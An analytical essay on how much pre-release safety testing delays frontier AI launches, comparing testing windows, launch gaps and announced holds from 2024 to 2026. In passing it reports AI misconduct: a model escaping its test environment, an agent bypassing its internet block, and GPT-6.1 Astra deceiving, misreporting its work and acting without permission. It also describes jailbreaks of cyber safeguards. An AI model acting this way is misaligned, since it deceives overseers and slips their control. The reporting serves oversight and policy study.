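The published testing windows did not shrink steadily. METR's tests of OpenAI's models give the best comparison over time because the tester and the developer stay the same. METR had 6 days with o1-preview and 12 with o1-mini in September 2024, 7 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 15 or more with o3 in April, three weeks with GPT-5 in August and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Its windows mostly grew in the year after o1-preview. When the Financial Times reported that testing had shrunk to days, METR was getting more time with o3 than with any earlier model in the table. UK AISI's windows at Anthropic were shorter, at no more than five working days, then six, then three, but three windows are too few to show a trend.

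If outside testers' time shrank by months, most of that drop probably came before September 2024. OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, about ten weeks before the 13 May launch and six weeks after it. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024. By September, METR's testing time was measured in days. But the GPT-4o figure again covers a whole programme, so one tester may have had a week and another two months.

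Some testers told Axios in 2026 that they get far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". This may well be true of them. The published testing windows cover only a few of the organisations that test models, and others could have lost weeks of testing time without anyone publishing the dates.

Some outside testers had longer, at least according to the companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, compared eight AI developers, drawing partly on a survey of the companies. It reported the longest unbroken access any outside tester had before release.

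| Developer and model | Longest outside access before release |
|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No length, only UK AISI's starting date |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No length, though outside tests took place |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | "Not Mentioned" |

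Google and xAI didn't name their testers, so only OpenAI's figure can be compared with a tester's own account. METR reported having GPT-5 for three weeks, which is consistent with that figure. The figures are maximums, so a company could report five weeks if one tester had the model for five weeks and nine others had it for two days. Both companies also capped how many queries testers could send, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers.

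xAI's long window needn't mean a long delay. xAI told the institute that its outside testers had finished before the company's staff began to use the model widely, which presumably left time for other work before launch. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 ended only after broad internal use had begun. Five weeks early in the process could delay a launch less than one week at the end of it.

Much of the record is missing because testers aren't free to publish it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers must keep the contract terms and anything they learn from an unreleased model confidential, and they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. The only length of time given in the post is for a "multi-week" review of OpenAI's test methods for gpt-oss, its freely downloadable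 models. The outside reviewers read OpenAI's results instead of repeating the tests.

Testers also have a reason not to complain. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to both short testing windows and limited connections.

It is unclear which way the gaps bias the table. METR often mentions the length of its work as a limitation, which would overrepresent short windows, while companies answering a survey would rather report long ones. More dates may become public, since the confidentiality duty in OpenAI's extracts mostly lapses after two years.

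## How much of the gap is testing and how much is other work

Outside testers usually get a model for days or weeks, but the gap between the end of pretraining and the launch can last months. One can estimate how much of that time testing added by comparing developers that report a lot of testing with one that reports little, or by comparing the dates of a particular test with the dates of the launch and the other work.

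### xAI's gaps and OpenAI's

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the natural choice for the comparison because it has published little about safety tests before launch. If xAI needs about six weeks to get from pretraining to launch with hardly any testing, then other developers probably need about six weeks for their other work too. Only the days beyond that would need testing as an explanation.

Musk announced around 4 January 2025 that Grok 3 had finished pretraining, and xAI launched the model on 17 February, about 44 days later. *Grok 3 Launches Today* (Shein, 2025) reports that Musk announced the launch the week before at a summit in Dubai and said Grok 3 had beaten every released model his company knew of in its tests so far. Those tests evidently measured how capable the model was, not how dangerous. METR's *Evaluation reports*, which lists its published evaluations, includes GPT-4.5 and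 Claude 3.7 from the same spring but not Grok 3.

Musk expected to go much faster with V9-Medium, a model three times the size of its predecessor. He wrote on 25 May 2026 that it had finished training and would come out in two to three weeks (8 to 15 June). The post appears in *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), a news item from BASENOR, a Tesla accessories shop. "Finished training" didn't include post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers had started, and reinforcement learning was due to begin within days, so the two to three weeks had to cover most of post-training as well as any safety tests. Because Musk's figure is a forecast and could slip, it can't be treated as a measured gap.

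OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Its pretraining is usually said to have ended on 24 March, which makes the gap 30 days.

| Model | Pretraining over by | Launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | About 4 January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 44 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 March 2026, reportedly | 23 April 2026 | 30 days, probably more |
| Grok V9-Medium | 25 May 2026 | Forecast for 8 to 15 June 2026 | 14 to 21 days, forecast only |

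Subtracting Grok 3's gap from GPT-5.5's gives −14 days. This can't be the effect of OpenAI's long list of safety tests, because testing doesn't make a launch earlier. Either other differences between the companies affect the gap more than testing does, or one of the dates is wrong.

### Doubts about 24 March

The date given for the end of GPT-5.5's pretraining goes back to a report on 24 March by The Information, a technology news site, about a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees about a model codenamed Spud. The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, says that Spud had finished pretraining and that Altman expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks", but it doesn't give the day pretraining finished. A week later, *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called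 Spud* (Law, 2026) said that pretraining had been completed on 24 March. The date of the news story seems to have been mistaken for the date pretraining finished.

Pretraining was over by 24 March at the latest, so the gap was at least 30 days. Grok 3's 44 days are also a minimum, because Musk may have posted some time after pretraining ended, and it's unclear from these figures which company was faster.

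GPT-5.5 was the model codenamed Spud. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) gives the codename, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed it. When GPT-5.5 came out, some outside analysts doubted that it was Spud because 30 days seemed too short for post-training and testing a new model. Thirty days does seem short for that work.

SecureBio says it first had access to GPT-5.5 on 2 April, nine days after 24 March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the two checkpoints SecureBio tested reasoned well about how to plan experiments, but consistently recognised high-risk biology requests and refused to give detailed practical help. These were therefore not raw models, and getting a raw model to that stage in nine days would be very fast. OpenAI also ran a large amount of reinforcement learning on the model. According to *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan,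 Nanos and Kruse, 2026), OpenAI and Nvidia were referring only to this reinforcement learning when they said they had trained GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 new chips, and it never used the full cluster.

Altman's own remarks may point to an earlier date. At an event on 11 March, he said that OpenAI was using its Abilene data centre to train what he hoped would become the best model in the world. If he meant GPT-5.5, and if the training was the reinforcement learning that Kan and colleagues describe, then pretraining had ended by then and the gap would be at least 43 days, almost the same as Grok 3's. He didn't name the model, so this is only a plausible guess.

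### What the comparison can show

About six weeks passed between Grok 3's pretraining and its launch, even though xAI published hardly any safety testing of the model. A gap of 30 to 45 days is therefore not evidence of a testing delay without dates for the tests themselves.

Grok 3's release can't show that testing adds no delay, partly because a company that publishes little may still test a lot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that have given METR access to their models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* lists Grok 4 among the models METR evaluated that summer, and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had Grok 4 for more than five weeks before release. Grok 3 may have had similar outside testing that nobody wrote about.

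The other difficulty is that tests run alongside other work. Suppose xAI spent 40 days on other work and then 4 days on testing, while OpenAI spent 30 days on other work and tested during 20 of them. The gaps would be 44 and 30 days, so OpenAI would have tested five times as long but had a gap two weeks shorter. With one model from each company, nobody can distinguish this case from one in which OpenAI had more chips or staff.

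It would be much better to compare two launches of the same model by the same company, which GPT-5.5 makes possible. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, on 23 April, but didn't release it through the API, which businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models, until 24 April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says API access needs different safeguards. Axios reported at launch that OpenAI was still adding protections against cyberattacks. An API customer may pass the model on to thousands of people OpenAI doesn't know, which makes it harder to trace misuse to one person.

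If everything else about the API was ready on 23 April, the delay was one day. This estimate is better founded than most in this field because it compares two release dates for the same model from the same company. It covers only the additional safeguards for the API. ChatGPT users may also have waited for safeguards, but the two dates don't show how long. Most of the day seems to have gone to work other than testing, since OpenAI describes additional safeguards and not additional tests.

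### METR's part in the launch of GPT-5

An alternative to comparing companies is to use dates that show how testing overlapped with other work before a launch. GPT-5 is the best case because three dates are known. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The preliminary results came 22 days after the checkpoint, which fits the three weeks of work METR describes, and the launch followed 6 days later.

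METR's evaluation delayed the launch by between 0 and 28 days. The delay was 28 days if OpenAI had finished everything else on 10 July and was waiting only for METR. It was zero if OpenAI was still busy with other work until 7 August, because the evaluation ran alongside that work.

It is debatable whether the 28 days should include the 6 between the preliminary results and the launch. OpenAI may have needed them to read and discuss the results and add them to the system card. METR was also still writing its report on GPT-5, which its list of reports dates to 7 August, launch day. But if the preliminary results would have been enough for OpenAI, METR's part was over on 1 August and the upper bound falls to 22 days. The table gives the delay under each assumption.

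| Everything else ready on | Delay if preliminary results were enough | Delay if OpenAI needed the 6 days as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 22 days | 28 days |
| 24 July | 8 days | 14 days |
| 1 August | 0 days | 6 days |
| 7 August | 0 days | 0 days |

The first row is unlikely. METR received a "first" checkpoint on 10 July, which implies that at least one more followed, so OpenAI was probably still changing the model. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts also spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints. If only safety testing remained, OpenAI would have had little reason to keep producing new versions, except to fix safety problems. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed between checkpoints.

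Microsoft's weeks very likely fell in the same period as METR's, so they don't raise the upper bound.

Some of METR's work needed OpenAI's help. METR asked the company to fill in an assurance checklist, a set of questions about whether the measured abilities and monitoring results might be misleading. METR also had an AI model read GPT-5's written reasoning to check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR calls the evaluation a big step forward, and it took more effort than earlier ones, but filling in a checklist occupies a few employees and needn't delay the engineers finishing the product.

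The same calculation works for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR got its first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and delivered preliminary findings on 14 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 19 November. METR's testing accounts for between 0 and 15 days of the gap, or between 0 and 10 if the preliminary findings were enough for OpenAI to launch. In both launches, METR's early results arrived on a Friday and OpenAI launched in the middle of the following week. This suggests that OpenAI had a launch week in mind and gave its testers a deadline just before it, though the timing may be a coincidence.

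For GPT-5.5, the dates suggest more clearly that SecureBio's testing added no delay. SecureBio's access ended on 9 April, two weeks before the launch, so something else must have held up the model during those two weeks. OpenAI may have been fixing problems that SecureBio found, but it doesn't mention any such fixes. Meanwhile, nearly 200 partners were trying out the model and sending OpenAI feedback on real use. Some Nvidia employees had it for several weeks, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Bank of New York was testing it in the weeks before the launch, mainly to see how accurate its answers were. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want these trials, and cancelling SecureBio's week of testing would not have shortened them.

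### GPT-4o's red-teaming began before the model was finished

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on it from early March to late June. They worked in four phases:

| Phase | Red-teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development, in single exchanges of speech or text |
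| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with the first safeguards, now also with images |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and candidates for release, with better safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in real-time conversation in the iPhone app |

Red-teaming could have delayed the May launch only between the day the model was otherwise ready and 13 May. The six weeks or so of red-teaming after the launch can't have delayed it, and OpenAI had nothing it could have released in early March, because the versions in the first phase were still in development. OpenAI doesn't date the phases, so outsiders can't say when the model was otherwise ready, but any delay was certainly less than ten weeks.

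OpenAI released GPT-4o in the middle of its red-teaming, but the release and the red-teaming probably concerned different products with that name. The red-teamers concentrated on risks from speech, and OpenAI was offering the new voice mode only in a limited trial when it published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI found no additional risks from text and images compared with GPT-4. Safety work could therefore have delayed the voice mode by weeks or months without delaying the text version at all, so a single delay figure for GPT-4o is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

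### The price of testing early

Overlapping testing with other work saves calendar time, but the testers may describe a model that nobody will use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that early access can produce findings the company can't act on, because they "will be obsolete with the updated system", which may have better abilities or new safeguards.

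GPT-4o shows how large the difference between an early version and the released one can be. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse when a user asked it to identify a person by voice. An early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%. The model was also supposed to answer cautiously about a speaker's accent and refuse to guess their intelligence. Its share of correct responses to questions about such traits rose from 60% to 84%. A tester who had only the early version would have overestimated how often the released model failed to refuse voice identification requests.

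Later training can also make a model more capable, in which case early tests will make it look safer than it is. This is the more worrying error, and it is why ARC's results for an early GPT-4 were such weak evidence about the version OpenAI launched.

Still, testing early can save time. GPT-4o's red-teamers found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then trained it to use only a few preset voices and built a filter that ends the conversation if the voice deviates from them. Had the testers found this a few days before the launch, OpenAI would have had to choose between delaying the release and shipping a known fault. But there is a limit to how early testing can start. OpenAI writes that most effective testing and repair happens after pretraining, and Ahmad and colleagues note that a model without post-training usually doesn't show everything it could do. Preparing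 special versions for testers also takes engineering time.

At the other extreme, testers can wait for the finished product. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers can see the full set of protections, including account monitoring, only in a released system, which users can already access. Developers mostly choose something in between, which leaves a few questions open at launch.

GPT-5.5 had two such questions. SecureBio tested versions that, according to OpenAI, "differ slightly from the deployed model", and planned to repeat its tests after the launch. The second, more serious question was whether the final safeguards worked. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI had developed a single method of attack that got the model to answer every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in response, but the version it then gave UK AISI was wrongly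 configured, so UK AISI couldn't check the final ones.

OpenAI launched anyway. It had some evidence of its own, since the final safeguards blocked all the confirmed severe cyber attacks from other red-teaming groups. It could instead have corrected the configuration and let UK AISI try again. The original attack took six hours, so another attempt might have taken days rather than weeks, though thoroughly checking a repaired system can take longer than breaking the old one. OpenAI saved that time by accepting some uncertainty.

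### The long gaps of 2023 and 2024

The belief that testing delays releases by months comes largely from a few older models. GPT-4's gap of about seven months is the best documented. The supposed ten-month gap for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, has a different starting point. Buck counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release of the first o1 models in September 2024. Q* was an early stage of the research that led to o1, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had a finished model then, so the ten months may include time spent developing it.

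Outside testing, at least by METR, accounted for very little of o1's ten months. METR first got access on 28 August 2024, so waiting for it could have delayed the release by at most 15 days, or about 5% of the ten months. Other testers may have started earlier. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because o1 depended on a new way of training models to reason at length before answering, and according to Buck the company was at first rather secretive about the method.

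Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a less clear case because Amodei didn't say which version he meant when he wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, about seven and three months before he wrote.

| Version | Gap if training was 9 months earlier | Gap if training was 12 months earlier |
|---|---|---|
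| June 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| October 2024 | 6 months | 9 months |

So his remark is consistent with a gap of anywhere from two to nine months. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training. If he meant only pretraining, the June version's gap was shorter than GPT-4's or at most similar. If he included post-training and meant the October version, Anthropic had a nearly finished model for at least half a year before releasing it, which would be surprising. The October version may also have been a new round of post-training on the same pretrained model. In that case, customers had been using a product of the same pretraining since June, so it would make little sense to count the months between June and October as delay.

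Redwood Research's view is that such gaps are largely a thing of the past. Buck argues that OpenAI had a comfortable lead after ChatGPT but has since lost much of it, and that it probably "can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore". (His post is better known for the figure of 2.5 months, which is his estimate of how far ahead of outsiders an AI company's employees are in useful knowledge of all kinds. It isn't an estimate of the gap before launch.)

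The newer dates are incomplete, but they fit his view. Grok 3 took at least 44 days and GPT-5.5 at least 30, probably somewhat more, and even a high estimate for either is well under seven months. But factors other than competition could also explain this. Goldman notes that GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, and that developers now improve models more through continuous small updates. Developers have also had years to build their tests and post-training methods. OpenAI worked on the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5 with outside experts for months, and it had begun adding them with GPT-5.2 the previous December. Safeguards built before a model exists add very little time to its launch schedule.

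A company can release models more often without shortening the gap for each one. If it works on several at once, it can release one every six weeks even if each takes four months from pretraining to launch.

Buck thinks the trend could reverse. If one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its own models were speeding up its research, it would face less pressure to release them and might prefer to keep using them internally. Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview could be an early sign of this, although safety concerns were also a reason for it.

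### Chips, unfinished training and bugs

Launches also come late, or reach some customers late, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The most familiar is a shortage of computing capacity, which limited access to GPT-4 at its launch. The Decoder reported that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora, its video app, partly to free up chips for its next model, Spud. At the GPT-5.5 launch, Brockman predicted in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "there's not going to be enough compute". None of this proves that a chip shortage delayed GPT-5.5.

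Safety tests of the newest models also need a lot of computing capacity, so when chips are scarce, a delay that looks like slow testing may be time spent waiting for computers. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each of ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, so this one exercise could have used a billion tokens. The model was still getting better at the limit, which suggests that a more thorough test would have used even more.

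Often the model isn't finished, as with Grok V9-Medium in May 2026. Its reinforcement learning hadn't begun, and BASENOR interpreted the two to three weeks before release as the time xAI needed to finish training. Nobody mentioned a safety review. If the launch came later than mid-June, slow post-training would be the first cause to suspect.

Ordinary technical faults also cause delays. To measure how well its models can help with AI research, OpenAI tests them on 20 problems that its own teams once ran into, such as a training run whose measurements suddenly looked wrong or a program with a well-hidden bug. According to OpenAI, each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs and launches. The company doesn't say which launches. If one of them slipped by two days during safety testing, an outsider would probably have blamed the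 tests.

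## Launches held back for safety in 2025 and 2026

A hold is a developer's announced decision to postpone, restrict or cancel a launch for safety or security reasons. Outsiders usually have to guess from dates whether safety work delayed a launch, so these occasional announcements are useful evidence because the developer names a cause. Sometimes the developer also gives the launch date it had planned, which is the closest outsiders get to P, the day everything except the safety work would have been ready.

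OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least five holds between July 2025 and November 2026.

| Model | Planned launch | Hold announced | What followed | Length by 30 November 2026 | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 14 to 18 July 2025 | 12 July 2025 | Release on 5 August | 18 to 22 days | Testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No date published | 7 April 2026 | Restricted release, then a successor for everyone on 9 June | 63 days | Restricted access, new safeguards |
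| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No date published | 7 August 2026 | Rollout from 3 September | 27 days | Repair |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 28 September 2026 | No release | 30 to 60 days past the plan | Repair |
| Unnamed newer models (Anthropic) | No date published | 30 November 2026 | No general release | Starting date unknown | Repair |

The last column is a judgement based on the reasons the companies gave, since neither company published a breakdown in days.

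### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, but only the second delay had to do with safety. On 10 June 2025 Altman wrote on X that the model would come later in the summer instead of in June, because his researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 12 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again, writing that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. If the original plan meant the last day of June, gpt-oss came 36 days late, and the safety delay caused 18 to 22 of those days.

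Tests before release matter more for a downloadable model than for a chatbot, because OpenAI can add filters to a chatbot or block accounts after launch but can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Anyone with enough chips and skill can also train the refusals out of a downloaded model, so a useful test has to show what the model could do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested them. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, though some of this work may have begun before 12 July.

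Altman didn't mention any fault that OpenAI had to fix. Unless its engineers found one during those three weeks and did not disclose it, gpt-oss is the clearest known case of a launch delayed by testing itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview could have delayed internal use by a day at most. It examined how the model might behave inside the company and had little to do with the hold that followed. On 7 April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of what other people might do with its hacking skills. Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that if anyone with a credit card could use the model, attackers would get previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase,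 so that they could find and patch such flaws first. Part of the delay was therefore spent repairing other companies' software rather than testing or repairing the model.

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June, the date of their joint system card. Mythos 5 was an update for selected organisations. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, was open to everyone.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, later listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was holding Mythos back from February to June, until stronger cyber safeguards were in place. Internal use began on 24 February, 105 days before 9 June, but Anthropic was still changing the model's training for some of the first 42 days. That leaves the 63 days after 7 April as the actual hold. Even these may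 not all count as delay, because Anthropic also needed time to produce the update, and it hasn't published when Mythos 5 was ready apart from its safeguards.

A good deal of testing took place during the hold, but much of it was of the repair and couldn't have started until there were safeguards to attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. If that means 3,000 hours, it is equivalent to 25 people working full time for three weeks.

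### Danger, chips or publicity

Some people doubted Anthropic's reasons from the start. Big Technology asked in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* whether the company was citing danger to hide a lack of computing capacity. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with a large new model and too few chips has good reason to serve only 50 customers, and citing danger sounds better than admitting a shortage. Anthropic was also spending heavily. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) mentions an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, presumably for computing capacity.

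If Anthropic did not have enough chips for a general release until June, then P was in June and the safety work added no delay, even if everything the company wrote about the danger was true.

The June launch is evidence against a chip shortage as the reason for the restriction. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they should need similar amounts of computing power, and a shortage would have been a reason to restrict both. Anthropic offered the version with safeguards to everyone and kept the other for selected organisations, so by June, at least, the restriction depended on the safeguards. This doesn't settle what happened in April, when Anthropic may have had less capacity and could easily have been motivated by both safety and the shortage.

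The other suspicion is that the restriction was advertising. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to say "most powerful", and noted that OpenAI was planning a restricted release for its own cybersecurity product. Anthropic's system card also reported that Mythos escaped from its test environment and that a researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park, a story that was bound to spread. Tech Trenches claims to have heard the same message since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless.

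Zvi thinks the two cases differ because OpenAI had only a vague worry about GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could cite specific flaws that Mythos had found. He admits he is taking Anthropic's word for much of this. But he argues that a bluff would have backfired quickly, because Anthropic had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and was working with the biggest technology and security firms.

The partners' involvement is the stronger evidence that the danger was real. Microsoft and Google could check the claims against their own software, and Google competes with Anthropic, so it had little reason to join a publicity stunt. The reported warnings from the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve to large banks are weaker evidence, because officials may have relied on what Anthropic told them. Publicity could also have been a motive, since even a real danger can be good advertising. The length of the delay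 is the same whichever motive mattered more.

### Fable 5's suspension three days after launch

Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 three days after its release. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US Department of Commerce, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Anyway, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the order required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were American.

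The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), a "trusted partner" of the government had found one in Fable. CNN identified this partner as Amazon, whose cloud service also sells access to Claude. So Amazon seems to have alerted the government, and the Commerce Department ordered the stop.

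Anthropic thought the alarm was a misunderstanding. It complained that the order gave no details and that officials had described only one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company's reply that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders use this ability every day.

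Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". S in the formula would never arrive, because testers could always find another bypass. The government could argue that a narrow bypass matters more in a model with unusual hacking skills, but it never published a technical case, so outsiders can't judge how serious this one was.

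On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day, 19 days after the order. It is unclear how that time was spent. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds mostly like official review. But neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made, if any.

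Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, when the government let selected American companies and agencies use it about a week before the controls ended. This suggests officials cared at least as much about who had access as about what the safeguards could withstand. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also referred to "diversion risks", the usual export-control worry that a product will end up with the wrong people.

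The order came during a wider dispute between Anthropic and the government. In March the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting this in court. The dispute could support a suspicion that the jailbreak was a pretext, but it can't explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI complied, though it wrote that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

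The suspension does not count as a launch delay, because both S and P had passed by 9 June. If the department had acted two weeks earlier, the 19-day suspension could have delayed the launch, and Anthropic would have spent at least some of those days waiting for an outside body.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra after an accident during a test in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its new, stricter controls. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at that level could, with the right tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a human directing each step.

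OpenAI was evidently still unsure when it wrote that it couldn't rule this out, but it built protections for the worse case rather than postponing everything else until testing gave an answer. By early September, when the rollout began, it was treating Astra as critical. The 27 days between the two announcements are only a rough guide to the delay, because OpenAI never published a planned launch date and the two-week pause in some of Astra's training may also have changed when the model was finished.

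OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. They also found that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

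Reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. CNA, which carried the Reuters story, wrote that the company was "scrapping" the release. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. OpenAI seems to have given no new date. On 30 November, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* still listed the rollout as halted. By then the model was 30 to 60 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release it. If it is never released, the formula can't be applied, because there is no launch date to count to.

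The fault is hard to fix because it is tied to the model's persistence, which OpenAI wants to keep. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on the "trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. If a lazy model is updating a program and reaches a locked folder, it stops and reports failure, whereas a persistent model looks for another way in and may find a password that nobody meant it to use. Training the model to stop at every obstacle would undo the improvement, so OpenAI has to teach it to distinguish a difficulty from a prohibition, and then run both sets of tests again.

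Releasing the model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem either. Anthropic was worried about misuse, which a company can reduce by choosing its customers and filtering their requests. But a model that goes beyond its instructions does so for honest customers too.

Some of the repair is ordinary product work, though. A coding assistant that misreports its work annoys paying customers, so OpenAI might have postponed such a model even without a safety team.

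The timing also gives sceptics some support, because OpenAI confirmed the hold one day before its developer conference and before a meeting of AI executives with President Trump, when it stood to benefit from looking careful. But OpenAI also gave up a chance to show off a new model at the conference, and it named particular faults in a product it hoped to sell. Both make it less likely that the hold was only for show.

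### Pauses in training

Newspapers sometimes confused this hold with a pause in training that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, but the two involved different models. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them and letting them use tools. According to OpenAI, the model in the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

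The pause may still have prolonged the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. If it was among the "most capable models" covered by the pause, OpenAI couldn't retrain it or test a repaired version until the pause ended. Beaumont reports that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gives no date either.

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 caused more confusion. In one essay Amodei described three separate measures:

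- Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, weren't good enough for more capable models.
- It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

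Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six-week delay to the release. But the passage he quotes from the essay doesn't say how long the release pause would last, and Scripps News and Mathur both connect the six weeks to training. Johnson's article implies that a finished model would come out six weeks late, when the six-week delay applied to a model that didn't exist yet.

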